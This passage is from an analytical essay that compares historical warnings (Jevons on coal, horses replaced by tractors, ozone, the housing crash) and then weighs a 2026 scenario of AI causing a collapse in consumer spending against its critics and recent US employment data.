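Managers also had reason to copy one another, because losing money doesn't look bad when everyone else loses it too. Banks sold many of their simpler loans but often kept the riskiest part, and they relied on being able to trade in a crisis. Rajan concluded that the chance of a "catastrophic meltdown" might have risen, though it was "still small". The crash three years later supports his account of how a crisis would spread, but we can't tell from one crash whether he had the probability right.

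Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied in *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (2005) that he did not find Rajan's discussion of market failure convincing. He thought the firms that employed these managers would restrain them to protect their own reputations. He also pointed out that output and inflation had been unusually steady for twenty years, and that credit had kept flowing between 2001 and 2003 even as share prices plunged and defaults rose. The rich country with the worst recent financial troubles was Japan, which still relied on the traditional banks that Rajan considered safer.

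Kohn's evidence came from a period without a nationwide fall in house prices, so it could not show what such a fall would do to banks. In 2007 and 2008, lenders did not know which banks held the bad mortgages, so they stopped lending to almost all banks. Unemployment doubled from 5% in December 2007 to 10% in October 2009.

Atif Mian and Amir Sufi later supplied much of the evidence for the final step. In *House of Debt* (2014) they report that American household debt doubled between 2000 and 2007, to $14 trillion. Debt concentrates losses on the borrower. If a family has an $80,000 mortgage on a $100,000 house, a 20% fall in the house's price wipes out the family's $20,000 stake, while the lender is still owed the full $80,000.

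Mian and Sufi compared counties to see whether such losses reduced spending. Between 2006 and 2009, spending fell by almost 20% in the counties where households lost the most wealth, and hardly at all where they lost the least. Restaurants and shops, which depend on local customers, cut more jobs in the counties where housing wealth fell furthest, while factories that sold to the whole country cut jobs everywhere. A general loss of business confidence would not easily explain this pattern.

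Greg Kaplan, Kurt Mitman and Giovanni Violante (2020) confirmed that spending fell more where housing wealth fell more. But they found no clear sign that a given fall in house prices reduced spending more where households had borrowed more heavily. The link between housing wealth and spending is well supported, while the separate role of debt is still disputed.

### The replacement of working horses

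| Year | Horses and mules in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1900 | 21.5 million |
| 1915 | 26.5 million |
| 1920 | 25.2 million |
| 1930 | 18.9 million |
| 1940 | 13.9 million |
| 1950 | 7.6 million |
| 1960 | 3.1 million |

These figures come from Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*. Other sources give slightly different totals for 1920, but all agree that nearly nine-tenths of the animals were gone by 1960. The argument that predicts this has four steps:

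1. Engines can do the work that horses do. (Cars and trucks before 1920, tractors mainly afterwards.)
2. They do it for less. (From the 1920s on large farms, and later on small ones.)
3. Horses find no other work that pays for their keep. (1920 to 1960.)
4. Owners stop keeping them. (Numbers fell in every decade after 1920.)

By 1915, the argument that machines would destroy demand for horses had a long record of failure. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* describes an English coach owner who predicted in 1831 that railways would bring the "annihilation" of his trade. He was right about long-distance coaches, whose number between Liverpool and Manchester fell within three years from 29 a day to one. But railways needed horses to carry people and goods to and from stations, and the number of horses working in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. In a 1915 sales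 booklet, a tractor company promised that farmers would always need some horses for light jobs.

The early tractors seemed to support that view because they could do only some of the work. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) reports that even in 1940 the United States had one tractor for every four farms. But a 1943 study in the South found that tractors cut the operating cost of some jobs by up to half compared with mules, and later models could do more jobs. By 1956 the average farm had about one tractor and less than one horse or mule.

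Economists often say that comparative advantage protects workers from machines, because people will always be relatively better at something. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* uses an example to show why it did not protect horses. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul one ton of goods five miles (five ton-miles). A tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. For each acre ploughed, the horse gives up five ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up ten, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

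A farmer who owns a horse and a tractor should have the horse plough an acre a day, which frees the tractor to haul another ten ton-miles. If hauling pays 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse adds $1 a day. But if keeping the horse costs $1.20 a day, the farmer should sell it. Comparative advantage shows which job suits the horse best, but not whether that job pays enough to keep it alive. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but horses also needed shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time.

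### Leontief's comparison with human workers

Wassily Leontief thought computers could replace people as tractors had replaced horses. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he warned that rising productivity doesn't show that workers have become more useful. If 100 horses bring in a harvest of 1,000 tons, each accounts for ten tons. If tractors replace 90 of them and the harvest stays the same, each remaining horse accounts for 100 tons, although horses have become less useful.

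He made the argument most fully in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), which Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. He argued that lower wages would only delay the replacement of workers, just as smaller rations of oats would only have delayed the replacement of horses. Machines can keep improving, but wages and rations can only be cut so far because workers and horses have to eat.

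Real wages and employment have not collapsed since then, though Conversable Economist notes that wages became more unequal. The lack of a collapse counts against Leontief's timing, but one could still come later, as it did for horses, which still had their work in 1915.

People can do a much wider range of work than horses could. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, pointed to people's common sense, new ideas and nimble hands, and expected these advantages to last at least another decade. That decade is over, and AI has eroded the mental advantages much faster than the physical ones. And a wide range of skills protects workers only while machines lack some of them.

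Human wants may protect workers for longer, because people often want a human teacher, athlete or therapist. Brynjolfsson and McAfee reject the usual claim that unlimited wants guarantee jobs, because demand for transport grew enormously without helping horses. But horses did benefit when people wanted horses in particular. Kilby reports an industry estimate of 9.2 million horses in 2003, when most were kept for sport and companionship.

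Albrecht (2026) argues in *You are not a horse* that human labour becomes worthless only if nothing that anyone buys involves a person at any stage. Suppose AI takes over 85% of the economy, and at least 30% of spending on the rest pays for human work. Workers would still receive at least 4.5% of all spending (0.15 × 0.30). But if their share fell to 4.5% from 60%, the economy would have to grow more than thirteenfold to keep total wages from falling.

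Albrecht also takes seriously an objection from the economist Philip Trammell, who expects AI to keep inventing products that compete with human services. New drinks similarly cut original Coca-Cola's share of the American soda market from half to less than a fifth, even though many people still liked it. Albrecht replies that people have so far spent more on services as they got richer, and that services tend to employ many workers.

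The remaining differences between people and horses are about income. People can own machines, and they can vote. Leontief had discussed both differences, although Brynjolfsson and McAfee say he missed a number of important ones. He described an Iowa farm family who worked far fewer hours than fifty years earlier and lived much better because they owned the machinery. He also joked that if horses had been able to vote, Congress would have found the money to keep 20 million of them at pasture.

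Conversable Economist objects that roughly nine in ten of that family's neighbours had left farming. Ownership is also very unequal, since the poorer half of the population typically holds about 5% of wealth. Voters can spread the gains more widely, as Alaskans did when they set up a fund that in 2014 paid each eligible resident $1,884 from oil revenue. Such payments protect incomes but not jobs, so Leontief could prove right about work without people sharing the fate of the horses.

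## What separated the failed arguments from the sound ones

Careful measurement separates only some of the sound arguments from the failed ones. Szilard detected neutrons and chemists timed the reactions that destroy ozone, whereas Wiener had little more than a comparison with slave labour. But one of the most carefully measured warnings of the nineteenth century also failed. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the English economist William Stanley Jevons argued that Britain's growth would end because its coal would become too expensive.

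### Jevons and the price of coal

Jevons did not expect Britain to run out of coal, and in the preface to his second edition he called the mines "literally inexhaustible". He was worried about cost. His argument had four steps:

1. British coal use keeps growing by about 3.5% a year.
2. Growth on that scale forces miners into deeper seams, and coal becomes much dearer.
3. No other source of power can take coal's place.
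4. Britain loses its industrial lead and stops growing.

Jevons took his growth rate from official counts of British coal output, which went back only to 1854. At 3.5% a year, the 83.6 million tons of 1861 would grow to 2,607 million by 1961. Britain would burn about 100 billion tons over 110 years, but the geologist Edward Hull had estimated that only 83 billion lay within 4,000 feet of the surface. The deepest mine at the time went down 2,500 feet, and Jevons thought an average depth of 2,000 feet would already double the price of fuel.

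Jevons saw that the exact amount of coal hardly mattered. If consumption grows by 3.5% a year, 83 billion tons last about 104 years, and 50% more coal adds less than 12 years. The growth rate matters far more, because at 1% a year the same 83 billion tons last 240 years. Jevons had taken the 3.5% rate from about ten years of records and extended it for a century.

He also examined the third step in detail. He calculated that replacing coal with wood would require forests two and a half times the size of the United Kingdom. Petroleum cost about £15 a ton, more than forty times what a mill paid for coal. Water wheels and windmills were close to their limits, while steam engines could still become two or three times as efficient, so he expected coal's advantage to grow. He allowed that someone might one day collect power from sunbeams, but thought this would destroy Britain's industrial lead.

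Jevons's growth rate implied that British coal output would reach 467 million tons by 1911, but output peaked at 292 million tonnes in 1913, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019). Some of his argument held up. Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* (2011) reports that output per hour of work fell from 0.14 tons in 1865 to 0.11 in 1913 as miners worked deeper and thinner seams, and that Britain then lost export markets to cheaper German coal. But Britain stayed prosperous. Coal met only 0.8% of British energy demand in 2025, according to Weimer's *Solid Fuels and Derived Gases* (2026), and about 3.8 billion tonnes that miners could profitably extract were still in the ground.

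*William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* (2014) says that Jevons's chief mistake was to underestimate substitutes such as petroleum and hydroelectric power. Substitution explains the late twentieth century better than the decades before it, because coal still supplied around 90% of British energy in 1950. The first step of his argument failed long before the third. Growth in coal use had begun to slow in the 1880s, and between 1924 and 1935 more economical use left industrial consumption 28% lower than it would otherwise have been.

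A royal commission set up in 1866 confirmed most of Jevons's analysis but rejected his growth rate. An adviser named Price-Williams later said he had told the commission that coal use was rising so fast only because Britain had recently adopted steam power, so the pace could not last. The Spectator's *A coalowner on coal*, from June 1866, objected that nobody could foresee conditions a thousand years ahead, although Jevons had written about a single century. Both critics were right to doubt him, but the magazine's objection would apply equally to any long-range warning, including a correct one.

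### Ten arguments compared

Ten of the arguments, including Jevons's, have clear enough steps and outcomes to compare. Rifkin's forecast covers a century and Frey and Osborne's covers two decades, and neither period has ended. Slichter changed his position between 1928 and 1932, and the four steps that explain the replacement of horses were worked out in hindsight, not by a forecaster in 1915.

"Yes" counts in an argument's favour, and a dash means the feature does not apply. "Ways out" are new jobs, new products and substitutes. In the scientific cases, they are other things that might happen to the neutrons or the chlorine.

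| Argument | Outcome | Links measured | Lost income traced | Responses allowed for | Looked beyond one industry | Ways out examined | Sizes and dates given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sismondi, 1819 | Wrong | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Malthus, 1820 | Wrong | No | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Jevons, 1865 | Wrong | Partly | – | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wiener, 1950 | Wrong | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
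| Ad Hoc Committee, 1964 | Wrong | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Leontief, 1983 | Wrong | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ricardo, 1821 | Mostly right | No | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Szilard, 1939 | Right | Partly | – | – | – | Yes | Partly |
| Molina and Rowland, 1974 | Right | Partly | – | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Housing warnings, 2002–06 | Right | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |

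A feature sorts an argument correctly if a right one scores "yes" or a wrong one scores "no". "Partly" leaves the case undecided.

Whether an argument examined ways out was the best test, classifying seven arguments correctly and one incorrectly. Sismondi, Wiener, the Ad Hoc Committee and Leontief gave too little thought to new kinds of work. Mokyr and colleagues note that economists of the Industrial Revolution also missed the new products that would create whole new sectors, so that a displaced weaver's children might become telegraph operators. Nobody in 1819 could have named that job, but a forecaster who predicts lasting unemployment needs a reason to think no such jobs will appear. There was such a reason for horses, since any remaining work had to pay for their keep.

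Jevons listed nearly every substitute for coal, but he mistakenly judged each by what it could do in 1865. Such a failure of imagination can also hide a real danger. *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants* recounts that James Lovelock and colleagues, who measured CFCs in the air, wrote in 1973 that the gases posed "no conceivable hazard". Molina and Rowland published their warning about CFCs the next year.

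Judging the arguments by whether their steps had been measured gives a verdict in only four cases, and the verdict on Ricardo is wrong. None of the ten writers or groups had measured every step at the time, so a reader who required that would have rejected all the right arguments along with the wrong ones. Which step they had measured mattered more. Writers on machines usually had figures for the labour that machines saved, which few people disputed, but assumed that the displaced workers would stay idle. The Ad Hoc Committee did look at job creation, but only in years of weak demand. Szilard and Zinn tested the doubtful step in their argument, which was whether uranium gave off extra neutrons.

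The arguments can be sorted by whether anyone had tested their most doubtful step. This criterion classifies seven cases correctly and does not settle the Ad Hoc Committee's case. It misclassifies Ricardo, who relied on an invented capitalist, and the housing forecasters, who could not test a nationwide fall in prices before it happened.

Checking whether an argument traced the lost income correctly separates the failed from the sound in four of the seven cases where the test applies. Wiener and Leontief, whose arguments failed, did not follow the money that employers would save, while Ricardo and the housing forecasters, whose arguments were sound, followed the losses. Sismondi and Malthus also followed the losses, but they misjudged how owners would use their gains and had no figures with which to correct the mistake.

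Checking whether an argument allowed for people's responses never gave the wrong verdict, but it decided only three of the nine cases. Most forecasters considered some response and then dismissed it. Few writers on machines expected people to take so much of the gain as free time. In rich Western economies, annual hours per worker fell from about 2,950 in 1870 to 1,500 in 1998, according to figures that Mokyr and colleagues cite. Molina and Rowland, by contrast, calculated what would happen at given levels of emissions, so a ban on CFCs could not prove them wrong.

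Judging arguments by whether they gave sizes and dates sorted three cases correctly and four incorrectly. Jevons, Wiener and Leontief all gave a date or a figure. A union leader whom Rifkin cited with approval in 1995 gave both, predicting that within thirty years as little as 2% of the world's workforce could produce everything people wanted. A date makes a forecast easier to check later, but it isn't evidence that the forecast is right.

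Whether an argument looked beyond one industry was the least accurate test, with two cases classified correctly and five incorrectly. The Ad Hoc Committee and Leontief used national figures and were still wrong. Slichter generalised from factories and railways in 1928, but counting him would raise the correct total only to three. The housing forecasters also started with a single sector, but they explained how its losses would reach banks, households and shops. Starting from one industry is a mistake only when the argument doesn't connect it to the rest of the economy.

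### How the ozone argument survived a wrong number

Molina and Rowland never had a reliable figure for the final step in their argument, the amount of ozone that CFCs would destroy. The Los Angeles Times' *Studies Renew Anxiety About Fading Ozone* (1986) gives their original estimate as 20% to 30%. In 1976, a US National Research Council panel put the eventual loss at 7.5%. It then more than doubled that figure, before later studies cut it to a few per cent. Jacobs's *New assessments of ozone depletion* (1980) reports that a British government study considered such estimates too uncertain to mean much. When the Antarctic hole appeared, Rowland said none of the models showed it, because "the chemistry's not there".

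All these estimates were losses, however. Laboratory measurements had established that chlorine destroys ozone, so new reaction rates changed the size of the expected damage but not its direction. A low estimate could also include a large loss at some altitudes. In one calculation, a 30% loss in the upper stratosphere and a 10% gain lower down, where there is more ozone, gave a total loss of 2%. In the late 1980s, scientists found losses in the upper stratosphere, as the 1974 argument had predicted.

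*The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s* (Guan, Santer and colleagues, 2026) used climate models and found that instruments as good as today's satellites could have detected ozone damage over the tropics as early as 1957. Most of that early damage came from carbon tetrachloride, an industrial solvent widely used before CFCs. Molina and Rowland therefore had an incomplete list of causes as well as a poor estimate of the effect.

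Jevons's conclusion was very sensitive to his uncertain estimate of how fast coal use would grow. Slower growth could turn a crisis within a lifetime into a distant problem. In the demand-collapse argument, even the direction of the effect is uncertain, so an error about how many new jobs appear can reverse the conclusion.

### Choosing features after the event

Anyone who scores these ten arguments already knows how they ended, which can influence which features they choose and how they mark them. Some of the apparent success could also be luck. If six useless features each decided eight cases by coin toss, the chance that a particular one would get at least seven right is only 3.5%, but the chance that at least one of the six would do so is about 19%. Examining ways out scored exactly seven out of eight. The question about the most doubtful link is even more suspect, because it is a revision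 of a simpler question that had already failed.

An argument's score also depends on the date at which it is judged. Szilard's argument scores well in 1939 but would have scored badly in 1934, although his conclusion was the same. A weak argument can have a conclusion that turns out to be right, so outcomes are an imperfect guide to which arguments deserved belief when they were made.

This comparison is skewed towards famous arguments. People remember these ten because they were strikingly right or strikingly wrong, and have forgotten hundreds of duller forecasts. Two other lists of past warnings have the same weakness. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* goes through predicted disasters, from nuclear war to overpopulation, and points out that civilisation is still here. The blogger algon33 picks warnings that people now mock and argues that many came partly true, since machines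 did put textile workers out of work. Each list suits its writer's case, and neither comes from a count of all the warnings made in some period.

The textile example also shows that a forecaster's record depends on which claims we score. Sismondi was wrong to predict a lasting glut but right that weavers would stay in an overcrowded trade. Ricardo's record looks better partly because he claimed less.

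Successful warnings are also hard to judge, because people may act on them and prevent the harm. Palladium lists CFCs among the problems that industry was able to solve, but most producers stopped only when a treaty made them. *The increasing threat to stratospheric ozone from dichloromethane* cites an estimate that the Antarctic ozone hole would have been 40% larger by 2013 without the treaty. A single year's outcome can also mislead. NOAA (2026), the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, reported that the weather caused greater ozone loss this year, although the long-term recovery is still on track.

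This problem probably does not explain why Jevons and the Ad Hoc Committee were wrong. Resilience finds that *The Coal Question* had little effect on British energy use, and President Johnson had signed his tax cut before the committee wrote to him. The problem is harder to rule out as a reason the demand-collapse argument as a whole failed. After the 1930s, governments did more to support spending, partly because they had seen demand collapse. If they had not learned from the Depression, machines might have done more damage.

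### Questions for a new argument

The cases suggest five questions to ask before the outcome is known, with the best supported first:

1. **What could prevent the predicted outcome, and why would it fail?** The answer should cover substitutes and new kinds of work, and it should hold even if they become much cheaper or better. A critic who expects new jobs to appear needs a reason too, as the horses show.
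2. **Which step do informed critics doubt most, and has anyone tested it separately?** Strong evidence for the other steps can't make up for a missing test here. Where no test is possible yet, as with house prices in 2005, the argument may still be right but deserves less confidence.
3. **How will people, prices and governments respond?** A forecaster should say whether the prediction assumes that nobody acts. Otherwise a successful response will later look like a false alarm.
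4. **Who receives the money that others lose, and what do they do with it?** The cases support this less well, because Sismondi and Malthus both had an answer. Figures on actual spending and investment are worth more than a plausible account of what rich people want.
5. **How large is the effect, by when, and would the conclusion survive if the least certain number were badly wrong?** Precise figures did not distinguish right arguments from wrong ones. The part about errors rests mainly on the contrast between coal and ozone, so it has the least support of all.

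## The 2026 argument that AI will collapse consumer spending

On 22 February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research revived the demand-collapse argument in *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, written with Alap Shah as a memo dated June 2028. In its scenario, US unemployment has reached 10.2% by then, and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. AI has worked better than almost anyone expected, and the office workers it replaced have cut their spending so sharply that companies are running out of customers.

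The authors called this a scenario, not a prediction, but investors sold shares. *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, a finance newsletter by Linas, reports that the Dow Jones index fell 821 points. Shares in the delivery company DoorDash, one of the essay's main examples, lost 6.6%, while those of the investment firm KKR lost 9% and IBM's lost nearly 13%. Some of this had other causes. In Noahpinion's *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economist Noah Smith links IBM's fall to an announcement by the AI company Anthropic that its models could handle COBOL, an old programming language. He thinks frightened traders sold shares in the companies the essay named.

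The essay contained no new facts, so the sell-off is poor evidence about the economy of 2028. It named companies and invented news headlines, and such details tend to make a story feel more probable, as in the problem about Linda the bank teller.

### The scenario in six links

The essay gives the most detail about its first step. In late 2025, AI agents become good enough to build business software in weeks, and companies can do the same work with fewer people. A company that used to spend $100 million a year on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI.

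The people who lose their jobs find work, but at much lower pay. A product manager who earned $180,000 at a software company ends up earning $45,000 driving for Uber. Hundreds of thousands of people like her crowd into service jobs, which pushes down pay there too. New kinds of office work appear, but AI can do most of that as well. Labour's share of national income drops from 56% to 46%.

Citrini Research calls the missing money "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. Machines don't buy holidays or restaurant meals. Companies put their profits into more AI, which lets them dismiss more staff, and Citrini sees "no natural brake" on this cycle.

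Prices fall in many industries. Commissions for buyers' estate agents, for example, drop from 2.5–3% to under 1%. The essay treats such cuts mainly as lost revenue for companies and contains little about what buyers do with the money they save.

Policy comes too late, and interest-rate cuts do little because the cause is not an ordinary business cycle. The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the proposals the essay discusses, including payments to households and taxes on AI computing, but political divisions could delay them.

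Sismondi and Reuther would have recognised most of this, but two parts are new. The first is that white-collar workers lose their jobs. The top 10% of American earners do more than half of all consumer spending, so in the scenario a 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. That calculation omits what many of the top 10% would gain as owners of shares and businesses for as long as higher profits lasted.

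The other part of the argument is about debt. In it, software companies that investors bought with borrowed money start to default in 2027. Life insurers turn out to hold many of the loans, and lenders begin to doubt the country's $13 trillion of home mortgages. This part is more like the housing warnings of 2002 to 2006, which proved right, than like earlier arguments about machines.

### Where the critics think it breaks

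Citadel Securities (2026), a large trading firm, disputed the first step. It pointed out that daily use of AI at work had been stable and that job postings for software engineers had risen by 11% in a year. It also expected that if companies tried to replace office workers all at once, they would bid up the price of computing until people became cheaper for some tasks. The argument about costs still applies, but AI agents have improved a great deal since February. How fast they spread now depends more on how quickly employers reorganise than on what the agents can do.

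The economist Brian Albrecht disputes the second link in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* (2026). He imagines an AI that is 100 times as good as people at coding and 10 times as good at care work. To do the care work a person does in an hour, the AI gives up the code a person writes in ten hours. People therefore have a comparative advantage in care, even though the AI is better at both. But horses had a comparative advantage in ploughing and were still replaced. If AI makes code so cheap that an hour's worth of human coding sells for $1, using the AI for an hour's worth of care gives up $10 of code, so a human carer cannot charge much more than $10 an hour. Albrecht accepts that wages may fall in such jobs. His argument shows that people would have some work, as the product manager who drives for Uber does, but not that their pay would hold up.

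Albrecht's objection to Ghost GDP is stronger. Every dollar of output is by definition a dollar of income for somebody. The company that cut its wage bill by $30 million pays $15 million of that to AI suppliers, who pay chipmakers, builders and electricity firms. The other $15 million becomes profit or lower prices. Either way, the money reaches someone who can spend or invest it. Citadel Securities made the same point about the whole economy, arguing that if output rises, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise with it.

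This rules out a year in which output grows while every kind of spending shrinks, but not a slump, because income also equalled output in 1932, when both had collapsed. In the scenario, real output starts to shrink by the second quarter of 2027. The critics can dismiss that part only if owners spend or invest what they gain. The essay's own figures suggest they would, since its big technology companies are still spending $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres. Citrini Research replied in advance that the companies buying AI spend less in total than before. That is true in the example, where the total falls from $105 million to $90 million, but somebody still has the $15 million saved.

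Tyler Cowen disputed the last three links together in *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?*, on Marginal Revolution. He argued that rapid progress would give people remarkable new things to buy, so they would not hoard their money. Falling prices would make their savings worth more, and the Federal Reserve could add money if spending still fell short. After that, he wrote, Say's law holds. He also asked where AI companies' revenue would come from if nobody could afford their products. He did not promise that everyone would be happy or that people would like the distribution of income.

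Lower prices sustain spending less reliably than Cowen and Albrecht suggest, because they also make debts harder to repay, as they did in the early 1930s. Krugman allowed for this in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*. He expected cheaper goods to raise real incomes outside the disrupted industries and lead other Americans to spend more. The only exception he saw was if the losers had so much debt that they had to cut spending by more than the winners increased it, and he found no evidence of that.

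The second half of the essay attempts such a case and gives the most plausible route from AI to a deep recession. But the borrowers it describes made 20% down payments and had excellent credit records, so they are much safer than those of 2007. Krugman could not think of a technology that had caused a recession while displacing an industry. The technology boom of the 1990s caused a recession when it ended.

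Noah Smith objected that the essay has no explicit model of the economy, so nobody can check why spending falls. He also thought governments know how to respond if it does, which concerns the sixth link.

### Engels' pause and the layoff trap

Some people who doubted the scenario still thought its critics had dismissed it too quickly. *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the technology analyst Paul Kedrosky brought up Engels' pause, the disputed period in which British output grew while wages stagnated. Robert Allen, who named the pause, told the Financial Times columnist Robert Armstrong that he thinks Britain and the United States have been in another one since the early 1970s.

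If Allen is right, the comparison with Britain gives good reason to worry about wages, the third link, but not to expect a collapse in spending, the fourth. Mill owners there invested their profits, so demand held up even though workers waited decades for higher wages.

A more ambitious defence came a few days later. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, asked why companies that can see the danger would not simply hold back. In their model, several identical firms make the same product. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so automating a task saves s = w − c. Some tasks are harder than others to hand over, so each further step costs more to integrate. Displaced workers recover a fraction η of their old income from new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the product. Each automated task therefore removes this much from the industry's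 sales:

ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

If N firms share the sales equally, a firm that automates a task bears only ℓ/N of the loss. Its rivals bear the rest.

Suppose the wage is $100. In the paper's illustration, AI costs 30% of the wage, workers spend half their income on the product, and they recover 30% of lost pay. Each automated task then saves the firm $70 and removes $35 of sales. Seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that automates loses only $5. Suppose also that integrating the next task costs $1 more for every 1% of tasks already automated. A firm acting alone stops at 65%, where integrating the next task would cost $65, the same as the $70 saving minus the $5 in lost sales. If all seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35 and stop at 35%.

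| Per original job | No automation | Rate that is best for all firms | Rate that firms choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 0% | 35% | 65% |
| Workers' income | $100 | $75.50 | $54.50 |
| Sales lost | $0 | $12.25 | $22.75 |
| Change in profit | $0 | +$6.13 | +$1.63 |

No firm gains by holding back on its own, because its rivals' layoffs cost it the same amount whatever it does. Agreeing to hold back does not help either, since each firm would do better by breaking the agreement. So workers and owners both end up worse off at 65% than at 35%.

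In this example, though, profits are still slightly higher than before anyone automated. The paper also describes a harsher case, in which firms automate everything and end up poorer than before. This happens only if integration costs nothing and automating each task saves less than it removes from sales. With these figures, AI would have to cost more than $65, so the harsher case can occur when AI is a little cheaper than people but not when it is nearly free.

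The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions. In the basic version, each firm produces as much as before and the price falls until everything sells. Revenue falls in dollars, but output does not, and each dollar buys more. The model also assumes that owners spend nothing on the product and that the $30 firms pay for AI never comes back as sales.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions. If owners spend some of their gains in the industry, the problem shrinks. With the figures above and no integration costs, owners who spent half of each $70 saving there would replace the whole $35. When integration is costly, firms still automate too much, but by less. Falling wages and new competitors do not remove the problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe modelling a single industry as a cautious choice, because layoffs in one industry also reduce spending in others.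 But money that leaves one industry can also be spent in another, such as data centre construction.

The paper proves that if workers' lost income does not return as spending, competing firms will automate too much even when they foresee the consequences. This is a narrower result than the paper's reputation might suggest, because the basic model assumes the fourth link, that the income does not return. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say they have identified a vulnerability, not diagnosed a crisis under way.

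They conclude that only a tax on automation, $30 a task in this example, would bring firms down to the best rate of automation. A universal basic income, meaning a regular payment to everyone, would leave the rate at 65%, but it could still prevent a collapse in demand by giving customers money to spend.

### If machines also do the new work

Earlier machines each did a limited range of work, so displaced workers, or at least their children, could move to jobs that machines could not yet do. Citrini Research argues that AI differs because every new job in the past "required a human to perform it", whereas AI keeps improving at the tasks displaced workers would move to.

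The essay's strongest point is that spending can recover without wages recovering. In the imaginary town with one employer, the owner could restore both by hiring the fifty dismissed workers to build a house. If a machine also builds the house, the owner can still spend the $500, but the money goes to whoever owns the building machine instead of to the workers.

The scenario depends on this happening quickly and across many kinds of jobs. Albrecht points out that about half of employment is in fields such as health care, construction and government. A hospital cannot replace its nurses at a mid-year budget review. In the essay itself, dismissed office workers move into driving and other services, where they lower everyone's pay, much as new recruits lowered the pay of hand-loom weavers.

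*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI competes with people for openings. When AI costs 70% of the human wage, firms expand from 250 positions to 312, yet about 12 fewer people have jobs and unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points. This happens even though 94% of dismissed workers find another job at some point. Even with dismissals banned, AI takes openings that five people would have filled. The size of the effect depends on the simulation's settings, but the example shows how firms can grow while employing fewer people.

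The same outcome is possible for a whole country under the scenario's own figures. If AI raises output from $100 to $110 and labour's share drops from 56% to 46%, workers' income falls from $56 to $50.60, or about 10%, while owners' income rises from $44 to $59.40. If owners spend or invest the extra $15.40, total spending rises by 10%. Output would have to grow by about 22% before total wages returned to $56, and even then the gains might go to different workers.

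Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has published economic scenarios of this kind, including one in which very fast growth coexists with 12% unemployment. Unemployment in that scenario is higher than in Citrini's crisis, where output collapses. In a policy paper, Anthropic says that AI may become a general substitute for human labour and that the central challenge is to share the gains widely, not to stimulate growth. An AI company has an interest in forecasting enormous growth but less reason to publicise forecasts of high unemployment.

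By November 2026 the case against the fourth link had become more radical. The argument was now that AI companies could supply the missing demand themselves. For example, an automated mine buys robots, the robot maker buys metal and computing power, and the computing company buys power stations, which need more metal. Each purchase is income for another firm, so total spending can grow without households buying anything.

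Investment already does some of this. In the first quarter of 2026, US consumer spending grew by 1.4% and business investment by 10.4%, according to Interactive Brokers' *Economic Update* (2026). Business investment is only about a seventh of the economy, but at those rates it added more to spending than consumers did, although part of the investment went on imported equipment.

Albrecht quotes another economist, Steinberg, who objects that investing in AI makes sense only if somebody has the income to buy what it produces. Malthus had the same worry about thrifty capitalists. The objection would be decisive if workers were the only possible buyers, but owners and governments can buy things too, and a company can keep building machines as long as its owners prefer growth to consumption.

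If AI companies can sell mainly to one another, the demand-collapse argument fails. Reuther's joke about robots that buy no cars implied a comforting idea, that employers need well-paid workers as customers. That idea would fail too, and owners would have one less reason to share their gains.

### Jobs, layoffs and spending so far

The scenario has no recession until 2027, so good economic figures from 2026 cannot refute it, though they can show whether its early stages are on schedule.

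| Period | Average monthly change in US payrolls |
|---|---|
| 2023 | +210,000 |
| 2024 | +122,000 |
| 2025 | +10,000 |
| January to May 2026 | +114,000 |
| June 2026 | +57,000 |
| November 2026 | −6,000 |

The figures up to May come from the bank BMO, which puts hiring in 2025 far below the 584,000 jobs that Fortune (2026) had reported in January. The federal government cut more than 250,000 jobs that year, and private employment would have shrunk without health care and social assistance. The June figure comes from the St. Louis Fed's *Flash Report* (2026), which puts unemployment at 4.2% and attributes the small fall mainly to people not looking for work. HRD America reported in December 2026 that unemployment was 4.0% in November. Hiring is therefore weak, while unemployment remains low.

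The scenario has job openings falling below 5.5 million in October 2026, with about 1.7 unemployed people for each opening, which implies roughly 9.3 million unemployed, or about 5.5% of the labour force. In November, the actual unemployment rate was 1.5 percentage points lower. Events are behind Citrini's timetable, though a delay of a year or two would not save many jobs if the rest of the argument were right.

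Layoffs that companies blame on AI are still few. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers ordinarily dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Goldman also estimates that data-centre construction employs 319,000 more people than its earlier trend would suggest. These are mostly not the people who were laid off, and many of their jobs will end when construction finishes.

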